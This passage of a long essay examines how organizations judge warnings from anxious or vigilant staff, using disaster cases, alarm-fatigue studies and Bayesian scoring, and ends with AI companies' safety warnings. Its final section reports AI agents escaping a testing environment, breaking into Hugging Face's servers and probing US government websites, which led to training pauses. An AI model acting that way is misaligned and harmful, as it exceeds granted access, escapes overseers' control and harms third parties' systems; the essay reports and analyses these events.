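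One experiment on emotion did include fear. Jessica Salerno and Liana Peter-Hagene (2015) had students discuss a murder case online with five other jurors, whose messages were scripted. Four agreed with the student, and the fifth held out. Students became less sure of their verdict when a man held out angrily and more sure when a woman did so in the same words (quoted as the main finding in Elite Daily's *It's Not All In Your Head*). Fearful holdouts had no influence, but neither did unemotional ones, so fear didn't help the speaker, but there is no sign that it did harm.

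Salerno and Phalen, in *Traditional Gender Roles and Backlash Against Female Attorneys Expressing Anger in Court*, later found that the people most likely to endorse traditional gender roles were biased against angry female lawyers. So the reaction to an emotional speaker depends on the emotion, the speaker's sex and who is listening. The same manager might treat an anxious man and an anxious woman quite differently.

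Managers also react to what people propose. In studies published in 2012, the management researcher Ethan Burris found that managers rated employees who challenged how their organization did things as worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and endorsed the challengers' ideas less. A warning that a model is not ready for release is nearly always a challenge, so vigilant people could get a poor reception because they give more warnings, even if managers treat each warning the same whoever brings it.

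An AI company could run the missing experiment fairly cheaply. It could show managers old incident reports, some about real faults and some about false alarms, and ask how urgently they would investigate each one. Half the managers would read that a report's author was known as a worrier, and the other half would read nothing about the author's temperament. Every author would need the same stated track record, because otherwise managers might reasonably assume that worriers are wrong more often.

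### Testimonial injustice

In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), the philosopher Miranda Fricker uses the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where prejudice leads a listener to give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. One of her examples comes from the film script of *The Talented Mr. Ripley*. Marge Sherwood rightly suspects that Tom Ripley has killed her fiancé, but the fiancé's father attributes her suspicion to female intuition, which he contrasts with facts.

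Fricker distinguishes injustice from honest error. If the father had had good reason to think that Marge often invented things, he would have been mistaken but would not have done her an injustice. The same distinction separates a fair discount for Carla's track record from prejudice against her nervousness.

Fricker also argues that testimonial injustice wrongs the speaker as a person capable of knowing things. On this view, a manager who ignores a report because its author is a nervous woman wrongs her even if the report was a false alarm. A company that judged its managers only by the accidents they failed to prevent would miss most such cases, because most warnings about rare hazards are false.

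Fricker points out that prejudice can also stop people from asking for someone's opinion, because they don't expect it to be worth hearing. Researchers who count ignored warnings would miss these cases, because the person never gave a warning.

It is less clear that Fricker's idea covers anxiety itself, because she is mainly concerned with prejudices about social identity, such as race or sex. A psychiatric diagnosis or the stereotype of a hysterical woman fits fairly well, but being known in the office as a worrier may not. If worriers do raise more false alarms, believing that they do isn't obviously a prejudice. It becomes one when a listener keeps applying that belief to a particular worrier despite evidence that this person is usually right.

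Marge's story also suggests that being dismissed can make a person more distressed. She grows more distressed because nobody believes her, and her distress then makes her easier to dismiss. In a Big Think video, Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism official, describes the same pattern in experts who became more strident when people ignored their warnings, which put listeners off further. Someone who meets such a person late in the dispute may think an anxious temperament caused the whole problem.

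### The observers on the Gaza border

On 7 October 2023, Hamas attacked Israel from Gaza, killed about 1,200 people and abducted 251. Some of the clearest warnings beforehand came from young women doing military service, who watched the border from surveillance bases. In the preceding months they saw practice raids, mock hostage-taking and farmers behaving strangely, according to The Namibian's *They were Israel's 'eyes on the border'*. The Australian Jewish News' *Surveillance soldiers warned of Hamas activity on Gaza border* also reports digging, mapping and training near the fence. The observers say they passed all this up the chain of command.

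Uzi Eran's Hebrew essay *Why Didn't They Listen to Them?* (2026) draws on testimony that the journalist Amos Harel collected for a book. Some observers prepared presentations and recommendations. When they warned that Hamas could cross the fence in seconds, they were told that anyone who got over the first fence would not get over the second. Commanders told them to keep watching the cameras and be quiet, because they were "the eyes, not the brain". On the day of the attack, Hamas killed 53 soldiers at the Nahal Oz outpost and kidnapped ten, seven of them observers, according to Israel National News.

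Several people blame sexism. One soldier told the newspaper Haaretz that things would have been different with men at the screens (quoted in The Jewish Independent, 2023). In Anchorage Daily News' *The female soldiers who predicted Oct. 7* (2024), an analyst said it was hard not to take chauvinism into account. The army declined to comment on why the warnings went unheeded or whether gender bias played a part. The observers were also very junior, and the effect of their gender can't be separated from that of their rank.

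A second woman, an experienced non-commissioned officer in Israeli military intelligence's Unit 8200, warned about the meaning of a Hamas exercise. A senior intelligence officer called her material "gold", according to Eran, but described the scenario as completely imaginary. Her case makes it harder to explain why the warnings were dismissed, because he evidently valued her information and still did not believe the attack could happen.

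Eran suggests that after years of routine security and limited rounds of fighting, officers had trouble seeing familiar facts in a new way. In November 2022, a military review counted 24 companies in Hamas's elite force but judged that only two, with no more than 70 fighters, could mount a coordinated attack. Officers who believed this would have found a warning of mass invasion implausible from anybody. Rejecting a warning for that reason can be a serious mistake, but it isn't prejudice against the speaker, and it differs from the three reasons that might explain Carla's treatment.

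None of these accounts measures the women's anxiety or shows that commanders thought of them as anxious. The Anchorage Daily News describes an observer at another post who shook and cried as she reported the attack. But gunmen were storming the fence in front of her by then, which would frighten anyone, and the commanders had rejected the observers' warnings long before. It would also help to know how many of the observers' earlier alarms had been false.

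*IDF admits grave failures ahead of October 7 Hamas attacks* (Krämer, 2025) reported that the army's own inquiry found serious mistakes before the attack, but the argument over who was to blame has continued. In October 2026, the former intelligence chief of the army's Gaza Division formally objected to the army's decision to blame him personally. Two months earlier, a group of bereaved and affected families had published testimony that people in the army were still afraid to raise warnings, according to *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* (Gordon and Rubinstein, 2026). If that is right, soldiers are keeping some warnings to themselves, and a count of ignored warnings would understate the problem because it would leave those out.

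### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber rings were meant to seal the joint, but rubber stiffens in the cold and seals more slowly.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had warned of this the evening before. In a telephone conference with NASA, Roger Boisjoly, Arnold Thompson and others advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature at the coldest previous launch. Forecasters expected temperatures below freezing for this one. The engineers pointed out that more soot had got past the seals on that previous launch than on any other, and that cold rubber had recovered its shape slowly in tests. But gas had also got past a seal on a launch at 75°F, and NASA managers thought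 this undermined the argument about temperature.

NASA's Lawrence Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then took a break to confer privately. One of them told the company's head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers approved the launch without the engineers' agreement.

The evidence was stronger than the engineers made it look. They focused on flights with damaged seals and did not show how many warm flights had come back undamaged. The presidential commission that investigated the accident counted seal damage on all four flights at 63°F or below, compared with three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights being among the seven damaged ones would have been about 1 in 300.

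So the managers overruled a good case that had been presented weakly. Boisjoly later testified that he could not quantify the danger and could say only that launching in the cold was "away from goodness". The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that NASA's engineering culture gave little weight to unquantified judgements, and that years of flying with damaged seals had made the damage seem acceptable.

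This case shows little sign of prejudice against an anxious or low-status speaker. Boisjoly was an experienced specialist in these seals, and in July 1985 he had warned in writing that their failure could kill people. He had specific evidence, so he looks more like the calm security expert in the earlier example than someone who reacts to faint signs. Reluctance to delay again seems a better explanation, because NASA had already postponed the launch several times. The managers also demanded proof that flying was unsafe instead of proof that it was safe.

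### Swine flu in 1976

People who think organizations should listen to more warnings rarely mention the American swine flu programme, in which the government did listen. In February 1976, a young soldier died of flu at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. Tests identified a type of virus that normally infects pigs and seemed to be related to the 1918 flu virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. It had infected an estimated 230 soldiers at the base.

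David Sencer, the director of the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended vaccinating the whole population, and President Gerald Ford announced the programme in March. More than 40 million people received the vaccine that autumn, but the pandemic never came. The government suspended the programme in December after doctors reported that some vaccinated people had developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Researchers later estimated that the vaccine had caused about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

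The alarm may still have been reasonable, since even a one-in-ten chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 would have been a good reason to have a vaccine ready. The response was more questionable. Russell Alexander, one of the government's scientific advisers, had raised the possibility of making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, which would have kept most of the protection and avoided most of the harm.

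Sencer ran a respected agency, but he also had a laboratory result, a frightening precedent and a remedy to offer. Comparing his treatment with that of the teenage conscripts on the Gaza border therefore doesn't show that status decides who gets a hearing. People who doubted the vaccine were giving warnings too, so a government that wanted to follow its most vigilant advisers in 1976 would first have had to decide which risk to be vigilant about.

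### Cassandras and Chicken Littles

People who know the outcome of an event tend to think it was easier to foresee. In 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a description of a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Those he told that the British had won judged a British victory to have been considerably more likely than did those who didn't know the result. Anyone who reads the Gaza observers' reports today has the same difficulty, because the practice raids now look like preparations for the October 7 attack.

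Looking back from disasters also biases which cases get studied. Suppose an organization receives 1,000 warnings, of which ten are right, and its managers ignore 90% of warnings regardless of who gives them. Nine disasters follow, and an investigator finds an ignored warning before each one. The managers also ignored 90% of the wrong warnings, but nobody investigates those. If half the people giving warnings were anxious, about four or five of the nine whose correct warnings were ignored would be anxious, which could easily look like proof that managers don't listen to anxious people.

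Clarke and R. P. Eddy, who also worked in national security, tried to draw a general test from such cases in their 2017 book *Warnings*. Clarke explains in *Cultivating Cassandras*, an essay in The Pennsylvania Gazette, that the project began when he noticed how often investigators found an expert who had seen a disaster coming. He calls these experts Cassandras, after the woman in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed, and people who spread baseless fears Chicken Littles. A reader, Ralph Gonzalez, commented under the essay that if he started a blog for every major city predicting a severe downturn, he would be right about a few cities and deserve no credit.

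Clarke and Eddy's test has 24 factors in four groups, covering the warning, the decision-makers, the person giving the warning and the critics. Users score each group as high, medium, low or absent (The Washington Times, 2017). There is no formula for combining the factors. Garber (2017), in *Warnings Finding Cassandras to Stop Catastrophes*, notes that Clarke and Eddy rely on an analyst's subjective judgement, so an analyst who dislikes nervous people could let that prejudice affect the score.

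According to Clarke, a Cassandra is a recognized expert who relies on data, feels personally responsible for giving the warning and has usually never predicted a disaster before. In an interview for Altucher's *Secrets in Life*, Eddy added high anxiety and, often, an off-putting personality. The anxiety criterion seems to come from Ein-Dor, since Clarke attributes "sentinel intelligence" to an Israeli psychiatrist and gives the example of someone who smells smoke before anyone else. If so, the criterion rests on the smoke experiment, which had no smoke-free groups for comparison.

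Many of the 24 factors help predict whether people will ignore a warning, not whether the warning is right. Decision-makers are more likely to reject a warning if the event has never happened before, if they don't understand the data or if they find the speaker unpleasant. They reject cranks' warnings for the same reasons. To show that anxiety or an unpleasant manner distinguishes Cassandras, Clarke and Eddy would need to know how common these traits are among experts whose warnings proved wrong.

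Clarke and Eddy also give different explanations for one of their main cases. Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, went to the US Securities and Exchange Commission six times with evidence that the investor Bernard Madoff was running a fraud. Clarke says that Markopolos was presenting mathematics to lawyers, who did not follow it. Eddy says that the officials thought he was obnoxious. Both may be true, but if Clarke's explanation is enough, a likeable analyst with the same evidence would also have failed.

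Many threat-vigilant people would fail the requirement that a Cassandra should not have predicted disasters before, because people with a low threshold for alarm warn often. The Gaza observers were conscripts, so they would fail the requirement of recognized expertise. Sencer and his advisers would probably meet the requirements for expertise, data and personal responsibility, although the pandemic they feared did not arrive.

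Clarke told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to MIT News, that Cassandras hand their data to other experts and ask them to prove it wrong. This is his most useful suggestion, and it doesn't depend on anyone's personality. It works best when the other experts can run a test. The climate scientist James Hansen, whom Clarke regards as a possible Cassandra, says he would have to melt Greenland to test his sea-level prediction in the usual way. A red teamer who has found a repeatable fault can give it to a sceptical colleague to test the same day, but one who fears what the next model might do may not have anything to test yet.

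## How much weight a warning deserves

Even if Carla's manager has plenty of time and no prejudice against nervous people, he still has to decide how seriously to take a warning from someone who gives a lot of them. He can work this out with Bayes' rule if he knows how common hazards are and how often the person flags hazardous and harmless cases.

### Alarms and all-clears

The calculation is easiest with odds. If one record in 100 is hazardous, the odds of a hazard are 1 to 99 before review. When a reviewer flags the record, the manager multiplies those odds by the reviewer's hit rate divided by their false-alarm rate. The calm reviewer in the earlier example flags 60% of hazardous records and 10.6% of harmless ones (11% after rounding), so a flag multiplies the odds by about 5.7. That makes them 5.7 to 99, a probability of 5.4%. The vigilant reviewer flags 89% and 40% respectively, so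 a flag raises the odds only to 2.2 to 99, a probability of 2.2%.

When a reviewer passes a record, the manager multiplies the odds of a hazard by the miss rate divided by the correct-rejection rate. This ratio is 0.45 for the calm reviewer and 0.18 for the vigilant one. The table gives the resulting chance of a hazard for this batch and for a riskier one in which one record in ten is hazardous.

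| Reviewer | Flagged, 1% hazardous | Passed, 1% hazardous | Flagged, 10% hazardous | Passed, 10% hazardous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 5.4% | 0.45% | 39% | 4.7% |
| Vigilant | 2.2% | 0.18% | 20% | 1.9% |
| Expert | 7.9% | 0.12% | 48% | 1.3% |

The manager should give more weight to an alarm from a calm reviewer than to one from a vigilant reviewer. The reverse is true of all-clears. Colleagues could easily overlook this, because a vigilant reviewer's alarms attract attention and the logs they pass don't. If a tester who worries about nearly everything reads a set of logs and is happy with them, the company has a good reason to spend its time elsewhere.

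This works only if she read the logs, so it makes sense to ask reviewers to sign off on each record instead of treating silence as approval. She also needs some skill at judging what she reads. The more anxious people in Lozano's study accused honest speakers as often as liars, so their judgments were no evidence of who was lying.

The weight a warning deserves depends as much on the base rate of hazards as on the reviewer. A flag from the vigilant reviewer means a 2% chance of a hazard in one batch and a 20% chance in the other. Some disagreements about whether to listen to a worried colleague may therefore come from different estimates of how dangerous the model is.

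### One reviewer screens, another checks

A company could have the vigilant reviewer read everything and send only the flagged records to the calm one. Out of 1,000 records, the vigilant reviewer would flag 406, including 9 of the 10 hazards. If the team raises an alarm only when both reviewers flag a record, and their errors are independent, it would raise an alarm on about 47 records. Each of those would have an 11% chance of being a hazard, twice the chance for a record flagged by the calm reviewer alone. But the team would catch only 54% of hazards, fewer than the calm reviewer would catch working alone.

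If both reviewers get the same impression from each record, the vigilant one saves a colleague some reading but finds no additional hazards, as in the earlier teams where two people had to agree.

In both cases the calm reviewer judges the same evidence by a higher threshold, which discards most of what the vigilant reviewer contributed. The second stage should look for new evidence instead, for example by rerunning the prompt 50 times or checking whether the model really opened the file. Suppose this investigation confirms 95% of real hazards and wrongly confirms 2% of harmless records. The team would find 85% of the hazards, and about half of its alarms would be correct.

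This requires 406 investigations, which would take one person about ten weeks at an hour each. A five-minute check that cleared most of the harmless records would help a great deal, provided it rarely cleared a hazardous one.

### Crying wolf

This arrangement also depends on the investigators taking the 300th flag as seriously as the third. Hospitals know this problem well, although their alarms come from machines. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* cites figures showing that devices in adult intensive care units produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and that over 80% of alarms need no action. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014), nurses checked 12,671 heart-rhythm alarms by hand, and 89% were false.

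Staff adapt to this by silencing alarms. In *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, one nurse said that if the same alarm kept sounding for a patient who had been there for days, she would "just press the button to silence it". Another described a colleague who had silenced a blood-pressure alarm and so missed a sudden drop. The patient survived but did not recover as well as hoped. Training seems to help only a little. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, nurses silenced, ignored or were slow to deal with 61% of alarms before they received a manual on managing them, and 53% afterwards.

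Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, studied the problem under more controlled conditions. Students ran a simulated chemical plant with an alarm system that, much like the vigilant reviewer, caught most faulty containers (80%) but also flagged many sound ones (40%). The researchers varied how common faults were, which changed how often an alarm was right. When only one alarm in ten was right, students eventually acted on about 16% of alarms. Ignoring most alarms was sensible, because students couldn't check them and lost as many points for a wrong response as they gained for a right one.

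In the next experiment, students could look at a container's data before deciding, which took about eight seconds. Almost nobody ignored the alarms any more. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked nearly all of them, and 98% of their responses were right. But in the groups where at most half of the alarms were right, students completed about a fifth fewer orders in their other task than students in the first experiment. Nearly doubling the time a check took made little difference, but giving students an additional task changed how they responded.

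This suggests that a tester's warning will be received better if it includes the evidence, as long as the people receiving it aren't overloaded. However, these students worked for about an hour at most, for small sums of money, and no colleague's feelings were involved.

The evidence from real disasters is less clear. About three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, meaning no tornado touches down in the warned area. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) estimated that a tornado kills 12–29% more people and injures 14–32% more in areas where the share of false alarms is one standard deviation higher. They had no data on how people responded to the warnings.

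Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done after recent tornado warnings. For each ten-percentage-point increase in a county's false-alarm ratio, the odds that someone took any protective action were about 18% lower. Yet people had little idea what the ratio was. Most counties had a ratio above 50%, but 65% of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale. It is hard to see how false alarms could discourage people who don't notice them, so something else about those counties may explain part of the difference.

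A later survey of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States found no such link. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) reported that a county's actual false alarm ratio did not predict whether people took shelter or other precautions, and that people who thought false alarms were common were slightly more likely to do so. They concluded that fears of a complacent public "may be overblown". In a study of flood warnings summarised by PreventionWeb, however, people who thought false alarms were common were less likely to evacuate.

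People also react differently to the same alarms. In Carnation, Washington, where the emergency siren has repeatedly gone off by mistake, one resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, while another drove to the evacuation site every time.

False alarms can clearly make people stop responding, but nobody can say how large the effect would be in an AI company. It would not have to be very large to matter. The vigilant reviewer flags 50% more hazards than the calm one. If engineers investigated every flag from the calm reviewer but only a random selection of fewer than two thirds of those from the vigilant reviewer, they would find fewer hazards through the vigilant reviewer. In the flood-warning model in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, more false alarms led to worse preparation and more damage, and the best warning threshold balanced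 false alarms against missed floods.

### Asking for a probability

Giving a probability with each faint warning may keep people from ignoring the warnings. In an experiment at the University of Washington, people decided whether to salt a town's roads before a cold night, with advice from a computer. They followed the advice less when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms, according to Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015). The researchers, LeClerc and Joslyn, also found that people followed the advice more and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

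A flag is more useful with a probability attached, because flagged records can differ widely in how likely they are to be hazardous. In the bell-curve model, the least suspicious record that the vigilant reviewer flags has a 0.5% chance of being hazardous, which is below the base rate. A record that looks as suspicious as the top tenth of hazardous records has a chance of about 17% or more. If the reviewer flags both and says nothing else, the engineers can't tell which to open first.

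In this model, the calm and vigilant reviewers differ only in when they speak up, so on average they would also give the same probabilities. The manager could then choose the threshold, which is arguably his job, based on how much harm a miss would do.

Real people's probabilities are less reliable. *Making better decisions in groups* (Bang and Frith, 2017) distinguishes calibration from resolution. A tester is well calibrated if about 5% of the records she rates at 5% are hazardous. She has good resolution if she rates real hazards higher than harmless records. Someone who rated every record at 1% in the earlier example would be perfectly calibrated, but her ratings would be useless because they wouldn't separate hazards from harmless records.

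An anxious tester might overestimate risks but still rank them usefully. Suppose that 6% of the records she rates at 60% are hazardous, and 1% of those she rates at 10%. A manager who knows this can read her 60% as 6% and her 10% as 1%. He can't correct the ratings of a tester whose numbers are unrelated to the hazards. This is another reason not to dismiss people just because they exaggerate.

Confidence is an even less certain guide. In a 2024 study of family doctors, *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, doctors who felt more confident were more often right about written cases, but when actors played the patients, confidence was unrelated to accuracy. Bang and Frith note that people tend to overestimate the likelihood of rare events when they learn about them from others and to underestimate it when they rely on their own experience. A tester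 who reads incident reports all day and a manager who has seen 30 uneventful releases could easily disagree for this reason alone.

### Combining several opinions

If several people have read a record independently, the manager can multiply the odds once for each reader, though adding logarithms is often easier. A flag adds 1.7 to the natural log of the odds if it comes from the calm reviewer and 0.8 if it comes from the vigilant one. A pass subtracts 0.8 if it comes from the calm reviewer and 1.7 if it comes from the vigilant one.

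When the calm and vigilant reviewers disagree, their opinions cancel out and the chance of a hazard stays at 1%, because they have the same sensitivity and their thresholds are equally far from the midpoint. A manager who always sided with either one would therefore be making a mistake.

A simpler rule applies to people who are equally accurate on hazardous and harmless cases. According to *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013), Nitzan and Paroush showed in 1982 that the best weight for a voter who is right with probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and someone who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4. One person with 90% accuracy therefore outvotes five with 60% accuracy, but not six.

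Using overall accuracy in this rule is a bad idea when hazards are rare. In the earlier example, a reviewer who never flags anything is right 99% of the time and would get a weight of 4.6, more than anyone else on the team.

The manager also has to estimate how competent each person is. The 2013 paper covers the case where he has only limited data, and *Towards Group Learning* (2022) models judges who weight experts by perceived competence. If a manager perceives nervous people as incompetent, he will give them less weight, and his prejudice will look like a mathematical result.

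Giving everyone an equal vote is reasonable when nobody knows whose judgment is better. *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found that pooling several readers' opinions of spine images improved the detection of both abnormal and normal cases. But when the readers differed too much in skill, the group did worse than its best member. The opinions also have to be independent. If Carla talks Ben into agreeing with her, his warning gives the manager no new evidence.

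### Keeping score

The Brier score, a common way to score probability forecasts, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 20% chance that a fault is real. If she reports 20%, her expected score is 0.2 × 0.8² + 0.8 × 0.2² = 0.16. Her expected score is 0.20 if she reports 0% to avoid looking foolish, and 0.25 if she reports 50% to get attention. She therefore gets the best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

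The score barely penalizes some serious errors about rare hazards. With one hazard in 100 records, a reviewer who gives every record a 1% chance gets an average score of 0.0099, while one who says hazards are impossible gets 0.0100. If a company counted misses 100 times as heavily to correct this, a tester who believed the chance was 1% would get the best expected score by reporting about 50%. A logarithmic score works better because it still rewards honesty and imposes an unlimited penalty on anyone who gives a 0% chance to something that happens.

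A score also takes a long time to become informative. In the earlier example, Carla's last nine reports were false alarms. The expert would have nine false alarms in a row 48% of the time, the calm reviewer 61% and the vigilant reviewer 82%, so the manager has learned almost nothing about which of them Carla resembles.

Warnings about disasters are even harder to judge. Suppose Carla thinks each release has a 2% chance of causing a serious accident, and her manager thinks 0.2%. After 20 releases without an accident, the evidence favours him by only 1.4 to 1. It would take about 127 such releases to favour him by 10 to 1. If there had been one accident in the 20 releases, the evidence would favour Carla substantially, by about 7 to 1, but the harm would already have happened.

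Researchers have looked for ways to score forecasters before outcomes are known. *ForecastBench* (2024), a test of AI forecasters, compares forecasts on unresolved questions with a human crowd's average forecast from the previous day. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which some participants earned money for predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records. These participants were more accurate than those who weren't scored, and nearly as accurate as those scored on real outcomes. *Surrogate Scoring Rules* (2018) approximated the Brier scores of more than 1,000 participants on over 100 geopolitical events from forecasts alone.

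These methods work well when the crowd is roughly right. They would be a poor way to judge a lone tester who has seen something the others missed, because she would get a bad score for disagreeing with them.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows why it is hard to decide how much weight a warning deserves. In 2022, it asked 169 experts and skilled forecasters about threats to humanity and had them predict one another's answers. Among the skilled forecasters, the fifth who predicted others' answers best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the fifth who predicted them worst. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) suggests that those who predicted others well plausibly understood their opponents' arguments best. But anyone whose own estimate is close to the usual one can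 predict others quite well just by assuming that they agree.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that accuracy on 38 of the tournament's short-term questions, which now have answers, had no clear relation to people's estimates of long-term risks. Skilled forecasters had on average given a 9.7% chance to the progress that AI later made on four measures, while experts had given it 24.6%, but the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Individual forecasters also did no better than they would have by always predicting no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen. An employee who always says that everything will be fine gains accuracy in the same way.

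A company can get more data by scoring testers on planted faults and by asking for predictions it can check soon. For example, Carla might give a 30% chance that a colleague will reproduce the odd behaviour within 100 runs. A good record on such predictions would be a reason to trust her about similar faults, but a much weaker reason to trust her about whether the next model will be catastrophic.

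### Whether scoring would keep people quiet

If Carla knows that someone is counting her false alarms, she may report only what she can prove, and the company would then lose the benefit of having hired a vigilant person.

Badly designed scoring would certainly discourage people from filing warnings. Even the Brier score does this if the company adds up scores only for the reports people file, because a perfect total is zero, each report can only add to it, and someone who never files gets zero. The company could avoid this by scoring everyone on the same records, including those they didn't flag. Or it could score each report by how much it improves on the base rate. If a tester gives a record a 5% chance of being hazardous when the base rate is 1%, she loses 0.002 points if it is harmless and gains 0.078 if it is hazardous. As long as she is right about the 5%, she gains points on average,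 even though 19 of 20 such warnings are false.

The company can also keep scores out of decisions about pay and promotion, and use them only to decide which reports to check first and how to interpret each person's numbers. It could record whether each false alarm was reasonable when it was raised, and treat the well-founded ones as good work. Many people already make this distinction. When Trainor and colleagues asked what a false alarm was, 41% of respondents described a warning that had been reasonable at the time, while 35% described one without good cause. *False alarms and near misses* (2023), from the UCL Warning Research Centre, recommends explaining afterwards why a public warning was false, and doing the same within a company may also preserve trust.

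This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Carla will notice if her reports always go to the bottom of the pile, whatever the company calls it. The engineers might also stop opening them. A report can't be scored until someone investigates it, so her record could not improve, much as the foxes that stopped digging could not correct their beliefs. To prevent this, the company could investigate a random tenth of its low-priority reports, however busy it is. For the vigilant reviewer's 406 flags, that would mean about 41 investigations, which would find one real hazard on average.

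## Warnings and stop authority in AI organizations

An engineer can check Carla's odd log line within a day or two. The best-known warnings from AI company staff have been much broader. Employees have said that their company is moving too fast, or that nobody will be able to control its next models. A sceptical manager can't test such a claim by rerunning a prompt 50 times, so its effect depends largely on who has the power to slow the company down.

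### The departures from OpenAI in 2024

In 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI much more capable than themselves, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to The Next Web, this was the first of several such changes. OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, which studied how prepared the world was for AI that matches people at most kinds of work, ended in October 2024 when its leader resigned. OpenAI disbanded the Mission Alignment team, a successor to Superalignment, in February 2026 after 16 months.

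Sutskever co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist, so if the company gave his team's warnings too little weight, low status wasn't the reason. Leike also complained of a shortage of computing power, but a company can refuse a request for more while believing everything the person asking says about risk.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2024, refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, although he expected to lose shares worth most of his family's wealth. The news site Vox reported on these agreements in May. OpenAI then said it would not enforce them and had never taken back shares that former staff had already earned.

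In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks they worried about did not involve breaking the law. They asked companies to stop banning criticism, to set up an anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body, to support open debate, and not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed. OpenAI replied that it agreed that debate was important and already had an anonymous hotline.

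In August 2024, Kokotajlo told Fortune that there was a "chilling effect" on people who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI, and that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had growing influence over what they could publish. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

The critics got results on the contracts, where their complaint was specific and the press could publish the documents. They had much less visible effect on how OpenAI divided its effort between safety and products. It is hard to tell whether the company dismissed their concerns, because a resignation shows that someone disagreed with a decision but not how strong the evidence was when the company made it.

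### What made OpenAI pause

The best evidence that AI companies act on danger comes from the summer of 2026. In July, a large group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI immediately stopped some of its research runs. In August, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had also paused reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold, and some other work remained suspended. OpenAI acknowledged that tightening security in its research environments had brought "great cost and delays".

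OpenAI said it was slowing down because of the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the level of hacking ability that the company calls "Critical". *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) also links the pause to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's announcement does not mention warnings from staff.

Staff had been applying pressure. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to help build a mechanism for slowing AI development if necessary. According to Fortune (2026), some people in the industry saw the training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic as a direct result of the letter. But according to the same article, the letter was a response to the incidents, which could have caused the pauses too. OpenAI's first restrictions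 came straight after the break-in and almost certainly before the letter. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, so junior staff weren't simply pushing reluctant bosses.

OpenAI's announcement doesn't settle whether any employee had warned before July that agents could get out of the testing environment. If someone had and nobody acted, the pause would fit the claim that organizations dismiss warnings until an accident happens. If nobody had, the claim wouldn't apply, and OpenAI reacted fairly quickly to what it learned.

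Under OpenAI's second reason, staff do get some of the credit, because somebody had to assess what Astra could do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* already required extra safeguards during development for any model that reached a Critical level, so the people who assessed Astra only had to show that it might have reached that level. They did not have to persuade anyone that this mattered. A tester who is bad at arguing with executives would benefit a lot from more thresholds like this agreed in advance, though they can cover only dangers that someone has already thought of.

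OpenAI paused training again on 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved in unexpected ways on US government websites. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that the company expected to have to "hit pause" again. Each pause followed an incident, and the measures were limited. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both slowing some work or releases, but that neither was stopping.

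### Jacob Coxon's resignation

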